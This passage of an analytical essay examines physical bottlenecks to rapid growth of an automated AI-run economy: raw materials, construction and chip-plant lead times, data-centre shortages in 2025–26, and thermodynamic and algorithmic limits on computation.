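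Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight sets of data from the past 50 years, which reduced the overall error by 18%. The recalibrated model still collapses from a shortage of resources, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the standard run. However, it fits the resource data slightly worse than the standard run does, which is a problem because resources cause the collapse. Nebel and colleagues also measure resource use by fossil fuel consumption and leave out metals, so their result provides almost no evidence that minerals limit growth.

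*A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) reran this version and found that it implied an industrial slump by 2025, which didn't happen. Warm then raised the initial resources by about a fifth to match world vehicle production, which moved the peak to about the present, but he accepts that the vehicle data can't show which resource figure is right. He also lists earlier World3 runs whose peaks range from 2010 to 2035. These misses show how much the date depends on the uncertain figure for initial resources. They don't refute the general argument that exponential growth can overshoot a limit, because the original scenarios weren't meant as predictions.

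Economists have long objected that World3 underestimates how people respond to scarcity. When a material becomes expensive, firms look for more of it, use less and try alternatives. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), a newer model with finite resources, also leaves out substitution and technical change, and it treats which limit binds first as an empirical question. For most metals, how easily manufacturers can find substitutes matters more than the size of the reserves.

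### Elements that are hard to replace

Factories need raw materials, however intelligent the AI that runs them, and better technology can't increase the amount of copper on the planet. But manufacturers could waste much less. Making some aircraft parts takes 20 tonnes of metal for every tonne that ends up in the aircraft. A product also rarely needs one particular element throughout, so limited supplies are most serious for small, specialised uses.

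One commenter on Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. He used this as a warning about electronics, which depend on gold, though he expected people to use less as prices rose. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that common rock can replace every ore, but it is a weak argument that electronics would stop growing soon, because most gold goes into jewellery and bars, which people could melt down.

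Dysprosium may be a harder case. Manufacturers add this rare earth element to the strong magnets in electric motors so that the magnets keep working at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so a robot that used them would need bulkier motors. Iridium supply is also limited. World output of seven to eight tonnes a year is enough for less than 20 gigawatts of one type of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen, although an older type needs no iridium.

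In each case, the shortage would make a product heavier, less efficient or more expensive, but rarely impossible to make. These penalties could add up, because a robot that needs bulkier motors also needs a stronger frame and more power. Binder's test doesn't capture this, because it makes mining more expensive but doesn't change what goes into each product.

Whether materials limit the size of the economy depends on how freely it can change which materials it uses and how much of each. A desert solar grid of 960 terawatts, the size at which direct warming reaches 0.6 kelvin, would need more caesium, iodine, tin and nickel than today's reserves contain. Each has another possible source or a way to use less, so heat would probably limit the grid before materials did. But if the rest of the economy kept its present ratio of copper to energy, it would need almost eight times as much copper as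 geologists know of or expect to find. An economy of that size would have to be made mostly of iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon.

Materials therefore seem mainly to limit which designs engineers can use. They would slow the first few doublings only slightly, unless a small industry such as iodine production failed to expand in time. They would limit the economy's final size only if some essential product needed a scarce element that engineers could neither replace nor recycle almost completely.

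## Chips, complex machinery and construction delays

A factory takes steel, energy and machine time from the day work starts on it, but makes nothing until it opens. An economy can therefore have all the energy and ore it needs and still grow slowly. The lag between committing an input to production and getting useful output from it matters more the faster the economy grows.

At today's interest rates, construction delays add little to the cost of a factory. At 5% a year, a two-year delay adds about 10%. But if the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, its output increases fivefold in two years, so an input tied up in an unfinished factory for that long costs five times as much as one used immediately.

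### Growth with a delay

Consider an economy that makes a single product and uses it as capital. Each unit of capital produces κ units a year, and the economy reinvests everything. Without a lag it would grow at the rate κ. With a lag of τ years, the capital that starts work today is what the economy produced τ years ago, when it was smaller:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \kappa\,K(t-\tau)$$

If capital grows exponentially at a rate λ, this becomes

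$$\lambda = \kappa\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

Since λ appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. If κ is 1 per year, the economy would double every 8.3 months with no lag. With a lag of 0.1 years, or about five weeks, λ is 0.91 and the economy doubles in 9.1 months. With a lag of three years, λ is only 0.35 and doubling takes almost two years.

| Output per unit of capital (κ) | Growth with no lag | Growth with a 0.1-year lag | Growth with a 3-year lag |
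|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.67 | 0.83 |

When the lag is short, growth stays close to κ, and better machines speed it up almost in proportion. When the lag is long, capital that is ten times as productive raises growth only 2.4 times, because κ now matters only through a logarithm:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}$$

Shortening the lag by 1% raises the growth rate more than increasing κ by 1% only when λτ is greater than 1, which means the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times. The three-year lag is just above this threshold, and halving it gives a growth rate of 0.48, the same as doubling κ.

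### How long things take to build

Builders commit materials gradually, so the average input sits unused for only about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai Gigafactory in 168 days, so the average wait was less than three months. Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish large industrial buildings in three to six months.

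In a more detailed version of his input-output model, he gives every industry its own lags. He removes all the time spent on permits and paperwork, and cuts most production times to about a third. He also cuts commissioning, the period when engineers test and adjust a new plant until it works, to about a third. Some waits have a physical minimum, because concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. With these lags, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.68 per year, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to about 12. Buildings account for most of the slowdown.

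Lags slow growth more while today's economy is still rebuilding itself. Under emergency running, a one-year lag in every industry raises the time needed to double utilities' output from 2.4 years to 5.6.

Binder counts the time needed to make a machine but not the time a buyer waits in the queue for it. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, an airframe nine to twelve months, and a ship's hull a year, but full order books can add years. Leaving out the queues is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily, since its suppliers would have expanded along with their customers. It is much less reasonable for the first few years, when everyone wants the same machines at once.

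### Why chip plants are slow

Chip production has some of the longest delays in industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* finds that it probably has the longest delays of the feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, while training a leading AI model takes about three months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that building a data centre takes one to two years, a major upgrade to a chip plant takes two years, and a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years.

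An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant gives some reasons in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each weighs 180 tonnes, costs about $300 million, and takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up in the plant.

The plant then has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. For the most advanced chips, this has usually taken one to two years. A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Simulations can't predict most of these interactions, so engineers have to process real wafers, study the failures and try again. AI could make the analysis much faster, but each trial would still take months.

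The engineer estimates that an AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of chip production from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1% over the next two or three years. Growth in advanced chip production would rise from 14% a year to between 17% and 18%. Humanoid robots would add very little, because leading plants already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs.

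The engineer says the 20 to 30% improvement is ultimately a guess. It seems reasonable for the period it covers, but that period is too short to infer much about an industrial explosion. If a chip plant takes two to four years to build, the plants already under construction will largely determine output over the next two or three years, whatever AI can do. The robots in this scenario also mostly look after existing plants. In an automated economy, they would build new ones, along with more factories for lithography machines and their parts.

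### Could chips hold back the whole economy?

A commenter on Binder's series expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, and thought it might hold back growth by the fourth doubling if not the first. The commenter worried that money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry so quickly, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's capital to slow it down much, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that more investment can make up for long lead times. He also said he hadn't studied the chip industry in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

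The lag equation gives a rough test of his reply. His tables give computing a payback time of about ten days, or a κ of about 36 per year. The table shows how fast computing could grow at that κ with various average lags between committing the inputs and getting a working data centre.

| Average lag | Growth limit (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1 week |
| 1 year | 2.6 | 3 months |
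| 2 years | 1.6 | 5 months |
| 4 years | 0.92 | 9 months |

An average lag of two years is about right for a plant that takes four years to build, and an average of four years also allows for a long struggle to raise yields. Even with a four-year lag, computing could double every nine months, faster than ordinary solar farms could with no lag. Long construction times alone probably wouldn't stop an automated economy from doubling every year, but they could well stop it from doubling every four months.

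To keep growing quickly despite long lead times, the industry would have to invest in a lot of capacity in advance. If chip production doubles every year and a plant takes four years to open, builders have to start 16 times as much new capacity each year as they finish.

Chip buyers could probably pay for far more plants and machines than they do now. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that about $6 billion of depreciation on plants owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, supported about $200 billion of revenue for the chip designer Nvidia in 2025. It also finds that one year of Nvidia's revenue nearly matched what the five largest makers of chip equipment together had spent on research and investment over the previous 25 years. These figures support Binder's point about cost, but they don't show how quickly the equipment makers could spend the extra money.

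A larger weakness in his reply is that the ten-day payback time relies on the middle of Carlsmith's very wide range for the computation needed to match the human brain. If AI workers needed a hundred times as much, the payback time would rise at least in proportion, to almost three years, and computing would limit growth more tightly than solar power does. The payback time would shorten again if AI later needed less computation. Until then, chips would be the bottleneck because the economy would need so many of them, even if it could build the plants quickly.

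*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the chip industry has used its own improved hardware to design and produce chips for decades. The industry grew faster than the world economy, but never explosively. This is a useful warning that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee accelerating growth. It is weak evidence about full automation, though, because the industry needed human engineers and customers throughout.

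### What a model of chip-making equipment would have to show

The input-output tables can't settle the dispute because they put lithography machines in the same row as much simpler machinery. A better model would treat each type of critical machine as a separate product and count it in units, not dollars. It would include how many lithography machines a plant needs for a given number of wafers, what goes into each machine, and what its suppliers need to make more mirrors and lasers.

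Estimating the average lag between using an input and making good chips in volume requires knowing how much of the total input goes in at each stage. Suppose a supplier spends six months building machines to polish mirrors and another six months making the mirrors. Assembling and installing the lithography machine then takes nine months, and raising the plant's yield takes a year. The first inputs go in two years and nine months before the plant makes good chips in volume, while the last go in shortly before. Nobody seems to have worked out the average lag for a whole chip plant and its suppliers.

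The time needed to raise yield may depend on whether a plant has a new design or copies an existing one. The one to two years in the Samsung engineer's account apply to companies that are advancing the technology. An economy that copied a working plant without changing the technology could probably avoid much of this work, especially if AI ran trials in many plants at once and shared the results. But if every copy still had its own problems, faster growth would leave a larger share of plants in this early, low-yield stage.

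Using older chip designs might be another way to expand computing capacity. A second commenter on Binder's series suggested that extreme ultraviolet machines could be hard to produce in larger numbers, while simpler chips would be much easier. A model would have to compare the cost of waiting for advanced chips with the cost of the extra simple chips, buildings and electricity needed to do the same work. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that shortages had spread to older kinds of plant, which were raising their prices. Those plants should still be able to expand more easily, because they don't need ASML's scarcest machines.

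Robots are also complex machines, but the evidence on how fast their production can grow is more encouraging. Binder cites an estimate by Epoch AI that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Epoch AI also finds doubling times of 10 to 16 months in established robot categories. These industries started small and could draw on suppliers that already served carmakers, so they might not keep up that pace as they grow. Still, their growth shows that complexity alone doesn't rule out doubling in about a year, even with human workers.

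Chips would be the bottleneck only if some machine or part had no substitute and its makers could not double their output as fast as the rest of the economy, even if they spent much more and started early. A complicated or expensive machine does not necessarily meet these conditions.

### What held back data centres in 2025 and 2026

The boom in AI data centres gives some evidence of what happens when one part of the economy tries to grow very fast. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $650 billion in 2026, so money was not the most obvious limit.

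Electricity supply often limited data-centre construction. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* reported Bloomberg's finding that American developers had planned 12 to 16 gigawatts of new capacity for the year but were building only 5. By October, The Week's *Data centers* reported that Goldman Sachs expected only half of planned capacity to materialise in the near term. Developers were short of gas turbines, grid connections and construction workers, and some also faced local opposition or lacked permits.

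Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*, a Romanian report on the same Bloomberg story, says that buyers of large transformers waited 24 to 30 months before 2020 and now wait up to five years. AI companies want to complete a data centre in less than 18 months. Electrical equipment makes up under 10% of the cost, but one missing item can delay the whole project.

Counting cancelled plans exaggerates the shortage, though, because developers apply for more power than they will use. In Britain, requests for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* explains that developers apply early and for too much because they may lose a place in the queue if they wait. A project can hold a place without a committed customer or complete financing. Even if half of the planned projects never open, a lack of electricity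 may not have prevented half of the useful growth.

Chips were also scarce, and chipmakers' customers were placing real orders. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the company's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, TSMC's two most advanced production processes were short of capacity too (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

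Memory may have been in even shorter supply. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and the manufacturer SK Hynix warned that shortages of the fast memory used with AI processors could last until 2030. By November, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, the American manufacturer Micron had sold more than three-quarters of its planned deliveries for the 2027 financial year.

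Idle equipment can help show which shortage was binding. *The Goal*, a September 2026 newsletter distributed by the energy-data firm Enverus, argues that if power were the main limit, unused AI chips would be piling up in warehouses and owners would be retiring older, less efficient chips to free up electricity for new ones. Its author had seen no such stockpiles, and customers were renewing contracts for old chips at higher prices than before.

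A large gas turbine ordered now would not arrive until 2031, but other sources of power are quicker. *The Goal* estimates that makers of fuel cells, piston engines and smaller turbines can supply about 25 gigawatts a year, while data centres add about 7.5. Fuel cells and piston engines often take 18 to 24 months to start working. The hard part is getting reliable power, with permits, to a particular site on time.

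This is fairly good evidence that chips, packaging and memory set the overall pace for much of 2026, while power determined which projects opened on time. It isn't conclusive, because companies seldom disclose idle chips and one analyst may not find them all. Power could also soon become the main limit, as *The Goal* expects chip supply to improve while power gets harder to deliver. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, warned investors that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centres can use. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were counting on the same few customers, who can build data centres only so fast.

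### From a data-centre boom to an automated economy

Some of these delays would shrink if robots could do all the work. A shortage of electricians would not last long, and construction could continue day and night. Permits depend on what governments allow, so present delays are weak evidence of how fast an automated economy could physically build.

Investors' caution explains much of the rest. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when memory prices collapsed, and a manufacturer that builds a new plant today is betting that demand will still exist in several years. TechRadar reports that most of the near-term growth in memory supply will come from better processes in existing plants, not from major increases in wafer capacity. In an automated economy that reinvested nearly everything and grew steadily, suppliers could plan for far more demand with less risk. But in the first years of an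 industrial explosion, they would face the same uncertainty as today, probably on a larger scale.

The boom weakens one of Binder's arguments. He argues that computing is unlikely to limit growth because it is a small share of capital, but electrical transformers are a small share of a data centre's cost and still stop projects. His conclusion may hold in the long run, because a small industry can double in size without taking many resources from other industries, but its customers have to wait while it expands.

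If an electrical transformer takes three months to make and the customer waits five years, nearly all of the delay comes from a lack of factory capacity. More factories could remove that delay without new technology, and an economy that had built them in advance would have had no queue. An economy that started with today's factories would first have to clear that queue and similar ones for memory chips, gas turbines and lithography machines.

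## How much computation a given amount of energy can buy

The workers in an automated economy are computers, so the economy needs energy to run chips as well as to make them. The energy each worker uses depends on how many operations it needs and how many operations a computer can perform per joule. If each worker uses very little, the energy supply hardly limits how many there can be, but if each uses a lot, running them takes electricity that could be used for steelmaking and other industries.

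### How many brains 20 terawatts could run

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, combines these numbers to estimate how many human brains a civilisation's computers could match in raw processing:

$$N = \frac{f\,P\,\eta}{C}$$

P is the power the civilisation uses, f is the share that goes to computing, η is the number of operations per joule, and C is the number of operations a brain performs per second. Sharma sets η at 10¹² floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work. This is about a quarter of the peak rating of Nvidia's B200 chip for training, because real programs also spend energy on moving data. With C at 10¹⁶, and all of today's 20 terawatts going to computers,

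$$N = \frac{2 \times 10^{13} \times 10^{12}}{10^{16}} = 2 \times 10^{9}$$

Two billion brain-equivalents is about a quarter of the human population. Each takes 10 kilowatts, while a real brain runs on about 20 watts.

Estimates of the brain's computation range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on whether they count only signals between neurons or also processing inside each neuron and slower chemical changes.

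| Operations per brain per second | Power per brain-equivalent | Number on 20 TW | Number on 1% of 20 TW | Number on 960 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kW | 20 billion | 200 million | 960 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 kW | 2 billion | 20 million | 96 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kW | 200 million | 2 million | 9.6 billion |

(The last column uses the solar power that deserts could supply before direct heating warmed the planet by 0.6 kelvin.)

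These counts treat all the energy people use as if it were electricity. Gurses (2026) calculates in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* that the world uses 2.3 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity it delivers. With today's power stations, the two billion would therefore fall to about 900 million.

Data centres drew an average of only 47 gigawatts in 2024, and Sharma assumes that machine learning made up 5 to 30% of their computing. That works out at between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents. (Sharma later writes of tens of millions, which these figures don't support.)

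With present hardware, eight billion brain-equivalents, about one per person, would need 80 terawatts, or four times the power the world uses. This casts doubt, for such hardware, on Sharma's conclusion that physical capacity is not what limits machine thought.

The demand would be much smaller by Binder's figures. He counts an eight-chip server as about 130 workers. If each chip draws a kilowatt, as the B200 does, a worker takes roughly 60 watts, and eight billion workers take half a terawatt. A server runs all week and an office worker works about 40 hours, which explains a factor of four in the gap between the two estimates. The remaining fortyfold difference must come from assumptions about the brain and how well the chips run. So with 2026 hardware, the energy for AI workers could be a small addition to world demand or several times that demand.

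Sharma stresses that a brain-equivalent is a unit of comparison, and that matching a brain's operations doesn't reproduce a mind. A program that does one job well might also need far fewer operations than a brain. The energy working AI systems use per finished task would be better evidence than any count of neural signals.

Higher efficiency would make the uncertainty matter less. Giving ten billion people one brain-equivalent each, at 10¹⁶ operations per second, would take half of today's energy supply if computing efficiency rose tenfold, 5% if it rose a hundredfold, and 0.5% if it rose a thousandfold. Sharma's scenarios for 2035 cover this range, with the thousandfold gain as the optimistic case.

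### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In a 1949 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a computer must use some minimum energy for every elementary step. Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that this minimum applies when a computer loses information.

Picture a bit as a particle that sits in one of two wells. A reset has to leave the particle in the right-hand well, wherever it started. The particle could be in either of two states before the reset and only one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At temperature T this takes

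$$E = kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

At room temperature, a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The energy required depends on how much information the computer loses. If every bit in a row is known to be zero, a machine designed for that case could in principle set them all to one without using any energy.

Gurses estimates that the energy used per logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, halving about every two years. Smaller components account for around five of those orders. One switching event in a fast chip took 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules in 2023, about 230,000 times the Landauer limit. If progress continued at the same pace, switches would reach the limit in about 35 years.

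Conventional chips would have to stop improving before they reached the Landauer limit, because thermal noise causes errors. In Landauer's model, a switch that dissipates energy E has a chance of at least about e^(−E/kT) of ending up in the wrong state. To keep this chance below one in 10¹⁵, the switch has to dissipate about 35 kT, or 50 times the Landauer limit. Each switching event could still become about 4,500 times more efficient. Designers could also save energy by using fewer switching events and moving less data. The supercomputer El Capitan uses as much energy as about 400 switching events for each bit of its results.

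Fast growth could use up the remaining room for efficiency gains within a decade. In Sharma's most extreme scenario, the computation used in the largest AI training runs grows tenfold a year until 2035. Even if the energy for those runs rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 1 million to 10 million, which would bring it close to the thermodynamic limit for ordinary logic at room temperature.

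Refrigerating a computer doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to surroundings at 300 kelvin. The total is the same, so the minimum falls only if the surroundings are colder.

### Computing without erasing

A computer could avoid Landauer's limit if it never lost information, so that each step could run backwards. Landauer thought such reversible machines wouldn't be useful, because they would fill their memory with intermediate results, and clearing it for the next program would use about as much energy as they had saved.

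Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that a general-purpose computer could be reversible at every step. The method, as Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, explains it, has three stages:

1. The computer runs the program and keeps a history of the information it would otherwise lose.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. It runs the program backwards, using the history to undo each step, until the history is blank again.

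Only the original input and the answer remain. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires a lot of temporary memory.

In principle, then, there is no minimum energy per step. Bennett discusses two kinds of imagined machine that would use almost no energy per step. In the first, proposed by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, hard balls bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors, and the pattern in which they come out gives the answer. The machine runs at full speed and loses no energy, but each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths. A starting error of one part in 10¹⁵ would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions, and correcting the paths takes energy.

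The other kind of machine relies on random thermal motion to push its parts forwards and backwards, with a weak force favouring the forward direction. It tolerates noise, but its speed is proportional to the force, so the energy it loses per step approaches zero only as its speed does. Living cells do something similar when they copy DNA into RNA, losing 20 to 100 kT per step.

A civilisation could get more computing from the same energy by building more reversible machines and running them more slowly. If the energy lost per step is proportional to speed, a machine's power use is proportional to the square of its speed. Four times as many machines, each at half speed, would use the same power and do twice as much computing. This would seldom be worthwhile in an economy that doubles every year, because capital is so valuable there. Reversible computing would better suit a civilisation that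 had reached its energy limit and could wait for results.

Some erasing is still necessary, because new memory must be cleared before its first use and noise will sometimes flip a bit. Correcting an error leaves a record of it, which the computer must eventually erase. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the minimum power for erasing these records as εkT ln 2, where ε is the number of errors per second. If one step in a billion goes wrong, the minimum is a billionth of what it would be if every step erased a bit.

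### Limits on speed and memory

Landauer's limit applies to energy that a computer turns into heat. Two other limits depend on the energy a computer contains, even if it uses none of it up. The Margolus-Levitin theorem comes from quantum mechanics, in which a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state. It gives

$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} \approx 6 \times 10^{33} \times E$$

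with E in joules and ħ as the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among many processors leaves the total unchanged, since each one runs more slowly.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

$$\text{bits} \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{26} \times R E$$

where c is the speed of light and R is in metres.

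Lloyd applies these limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it would contain 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The Bekenstein bound for a sphere five centimetres in radius with that much energy is about 10⁴² bits, but only black holes reach the bound. Lloyd estimates that a litre of very hot radiation could store 2 × 10³¹ bits.

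Such a machine would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at over half a billion kelvin. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's output. Heat would therefore limit a computer long before it reached the quantum limits on speed and memory. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit in each atomic nucleus could still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, far more than any present computer.

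### Getting rid of the heat

Unlike a data centre on Earth, which can pass its heat to air or water, a computer in space can only radiate it, at up to σT⁴ watts per square metre. That is 460 watts at 300 kelvin and 16 times as much at 600. At the Landauer limit, erasing a bit takes twice as much energy at 600 kelvin as at 300, so the hotter computer erases half as many bits per joule but eight times as many per second for each square metre of radiator.

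Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, applies this trade-off to computers that capture all the light of a star. If L is the star's power output, T* its surface temperature and T the temperature of the computers, the most operations they can perform per second is

$$r = \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{L}{kT\ln 2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_*}\right)$$

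The part in brackets is the largest share of the energy that any engine could turn into work, and the factor of 4/3 comes from the entropy of radiation. For computers at 300 kelvin around a star like the Sun, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ operations per second, each erasing one bit.

Colder computers would do more computation with the same starlight but would need much larger radiators. Wright finds that the rate of computation rises only with the fourth root of the computers' mass, so doubling the mass adds 19%, and doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. A civilisation that is short of material would therefore do better to put a small, hot swarm close to the star. The ideal distance for a single satellite doing physical work is only about 1.6 times the star's radius, but the temperature there would be over 4,700 kelvin, so in practice the satellite's melting point limits how close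 it can go. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, consider diamond parts at 80% of the highest temperature they can stand. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 9.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 3.4 times as much as at room temperature.

The computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that this gains nothing at the Landauer limit. Each shell's rate is proportional to the difference between 1/T for the heat it gives off and 1/T for the heat it receives. For two shells,

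$$\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_*}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{T_2} - \frac{1}{T_1}\right) = \frac{1}{T_2} - \frac{1}{T_*}$$

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, and the total is the same as for the outer shell alone.

The result may not hold for computers that use far more energy per operation than the limit, as today's do. If the energy they need per operation doesn't depend on temperature, nested shells can use the same energy several times as it flows outwards. By Wright's formulas, adding an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin to a shell at 300 kelvin would increase the area by less than 1% and the total work by about 60%. Bradbury's design might therefore be a good one for ordinary computers, even though it is a poor one for perfect computers.

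### Signal delay

A signal takes at least 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R, where c is the speed of light. Light travels 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip. In a swarm of computers around a Sun-like star, signals between distant parts would take roughly ten minutes, or nearly two trillion cycles of such a chip.

A swarm with more power has longer delays. At a given temperature, each square metre can radiate only a limited amount of heat, so the swarm's area has to grow in proportion to its power. Its radius and delays therefore grow with the square root of its power. A swarm with 10,000 times the power would have delays 100 times as long.

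*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about computers powered by the hot gas around supermassive black holes. If a black hole of a million solar masses is taking in gas at close to the maximum rate, computers at 300 kelvin would have to orbit about a parsec (3.3 light-years) away. Around the much dimmer black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they could orbit at about 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun. They would need less collecting area to capture the same share of its light, but that share would provide much less power. Signal delays around such black holes would range from days to years.

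Curtis and colleagues suggest that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such a system could act as one mind. They expect it to do most of its work locally and share results occasionally. Billions of AI workers with separate jobs could operate this way without much loss. A calculation in which every step depends on the one before would have to run in a small space, where heat is harder to remove.

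Large amounts of data might travel by courier. A spacecraft with a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) of memory on a 30,000-year orbit would deliver about as much data as a link running at a few gigabits per second for the whole trip. But a civilisation could run many links at once, so delay seems a more serious constraint than link capacity.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that advanced civilisations might gather resources early and then become inactive until they can do more computation with the same energy. They call this aestivation, the term for animal dormancy during hot summers, and offer it as a reason why astronomers see no signs of other civilisations.

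The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will cool to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which depends on how fast the universe expands. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as now. According to Sandberg and colleagues, there would be reason to wait for this cooling even with reversible computers, because they still have to erase errors and clear new memory.

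Charles Bennett, who developed reversible computing, disagreed. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that a computer doesn't have to send its entropy into the background radiation. It can use anything that isn't yet in equilibrium. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. An engine that runs on the temperature difference can power the erasing and put the entropy into the cold rock, until both rocks are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase is

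$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{k \ln 2}$$

where S is the entropy of the two rocks at the start and S_max their entropy at the end. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear, so waiting gains nothing. It would begin to pay only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference within it.

The reply seems right about the physics, but it assumes a civilisation that keeps its entropy in matter it controls. Wright's computers radiate their entropy into the sky, and Bennett and colleagues agree that radiating it too early sacrifices some later computing. But unless a civilisation can stop a star from burning, waiting doesn't save the star's energy, so the civilisation has little reason to leave sunlight unused while it grows.

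### Better algorithms

Physics limits how many operations a given amount of energy can power, but the number of operations needed to solve a problem depends on the algorithm. For some problems, computer scientists had expected the algorithm to matter more than any amount of energy.

A well-known example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Moving from today's energy use to the whole output of the Sun would multiply a civilisation's computing by about 2 × 10¹³ at the same efficiency, which is about 44 doublings and so enough for 44 more variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that even with the best algorithm, each added variable would multiply the work by at least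 some fixed factor greater than 1.

In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent in the running time can grow more slowly than the number of variables, so the same increase in computing power adds more variables when problems are very large. For example, if the running time were hypothetically 2^√n, a computer that could handle 6,400 variables on today's energy could handle over 15,000 with the Sun's output.

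The refutation alone is weak evidence that practical problems will become easy. An algorithm can be faster for enormous problems but slower for every problem anyone wants to solve, and whether 3-SAT has a truly fast algorithm remains open. But many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. Algorithmic limits therefore look less secure than thermodynamic ones.

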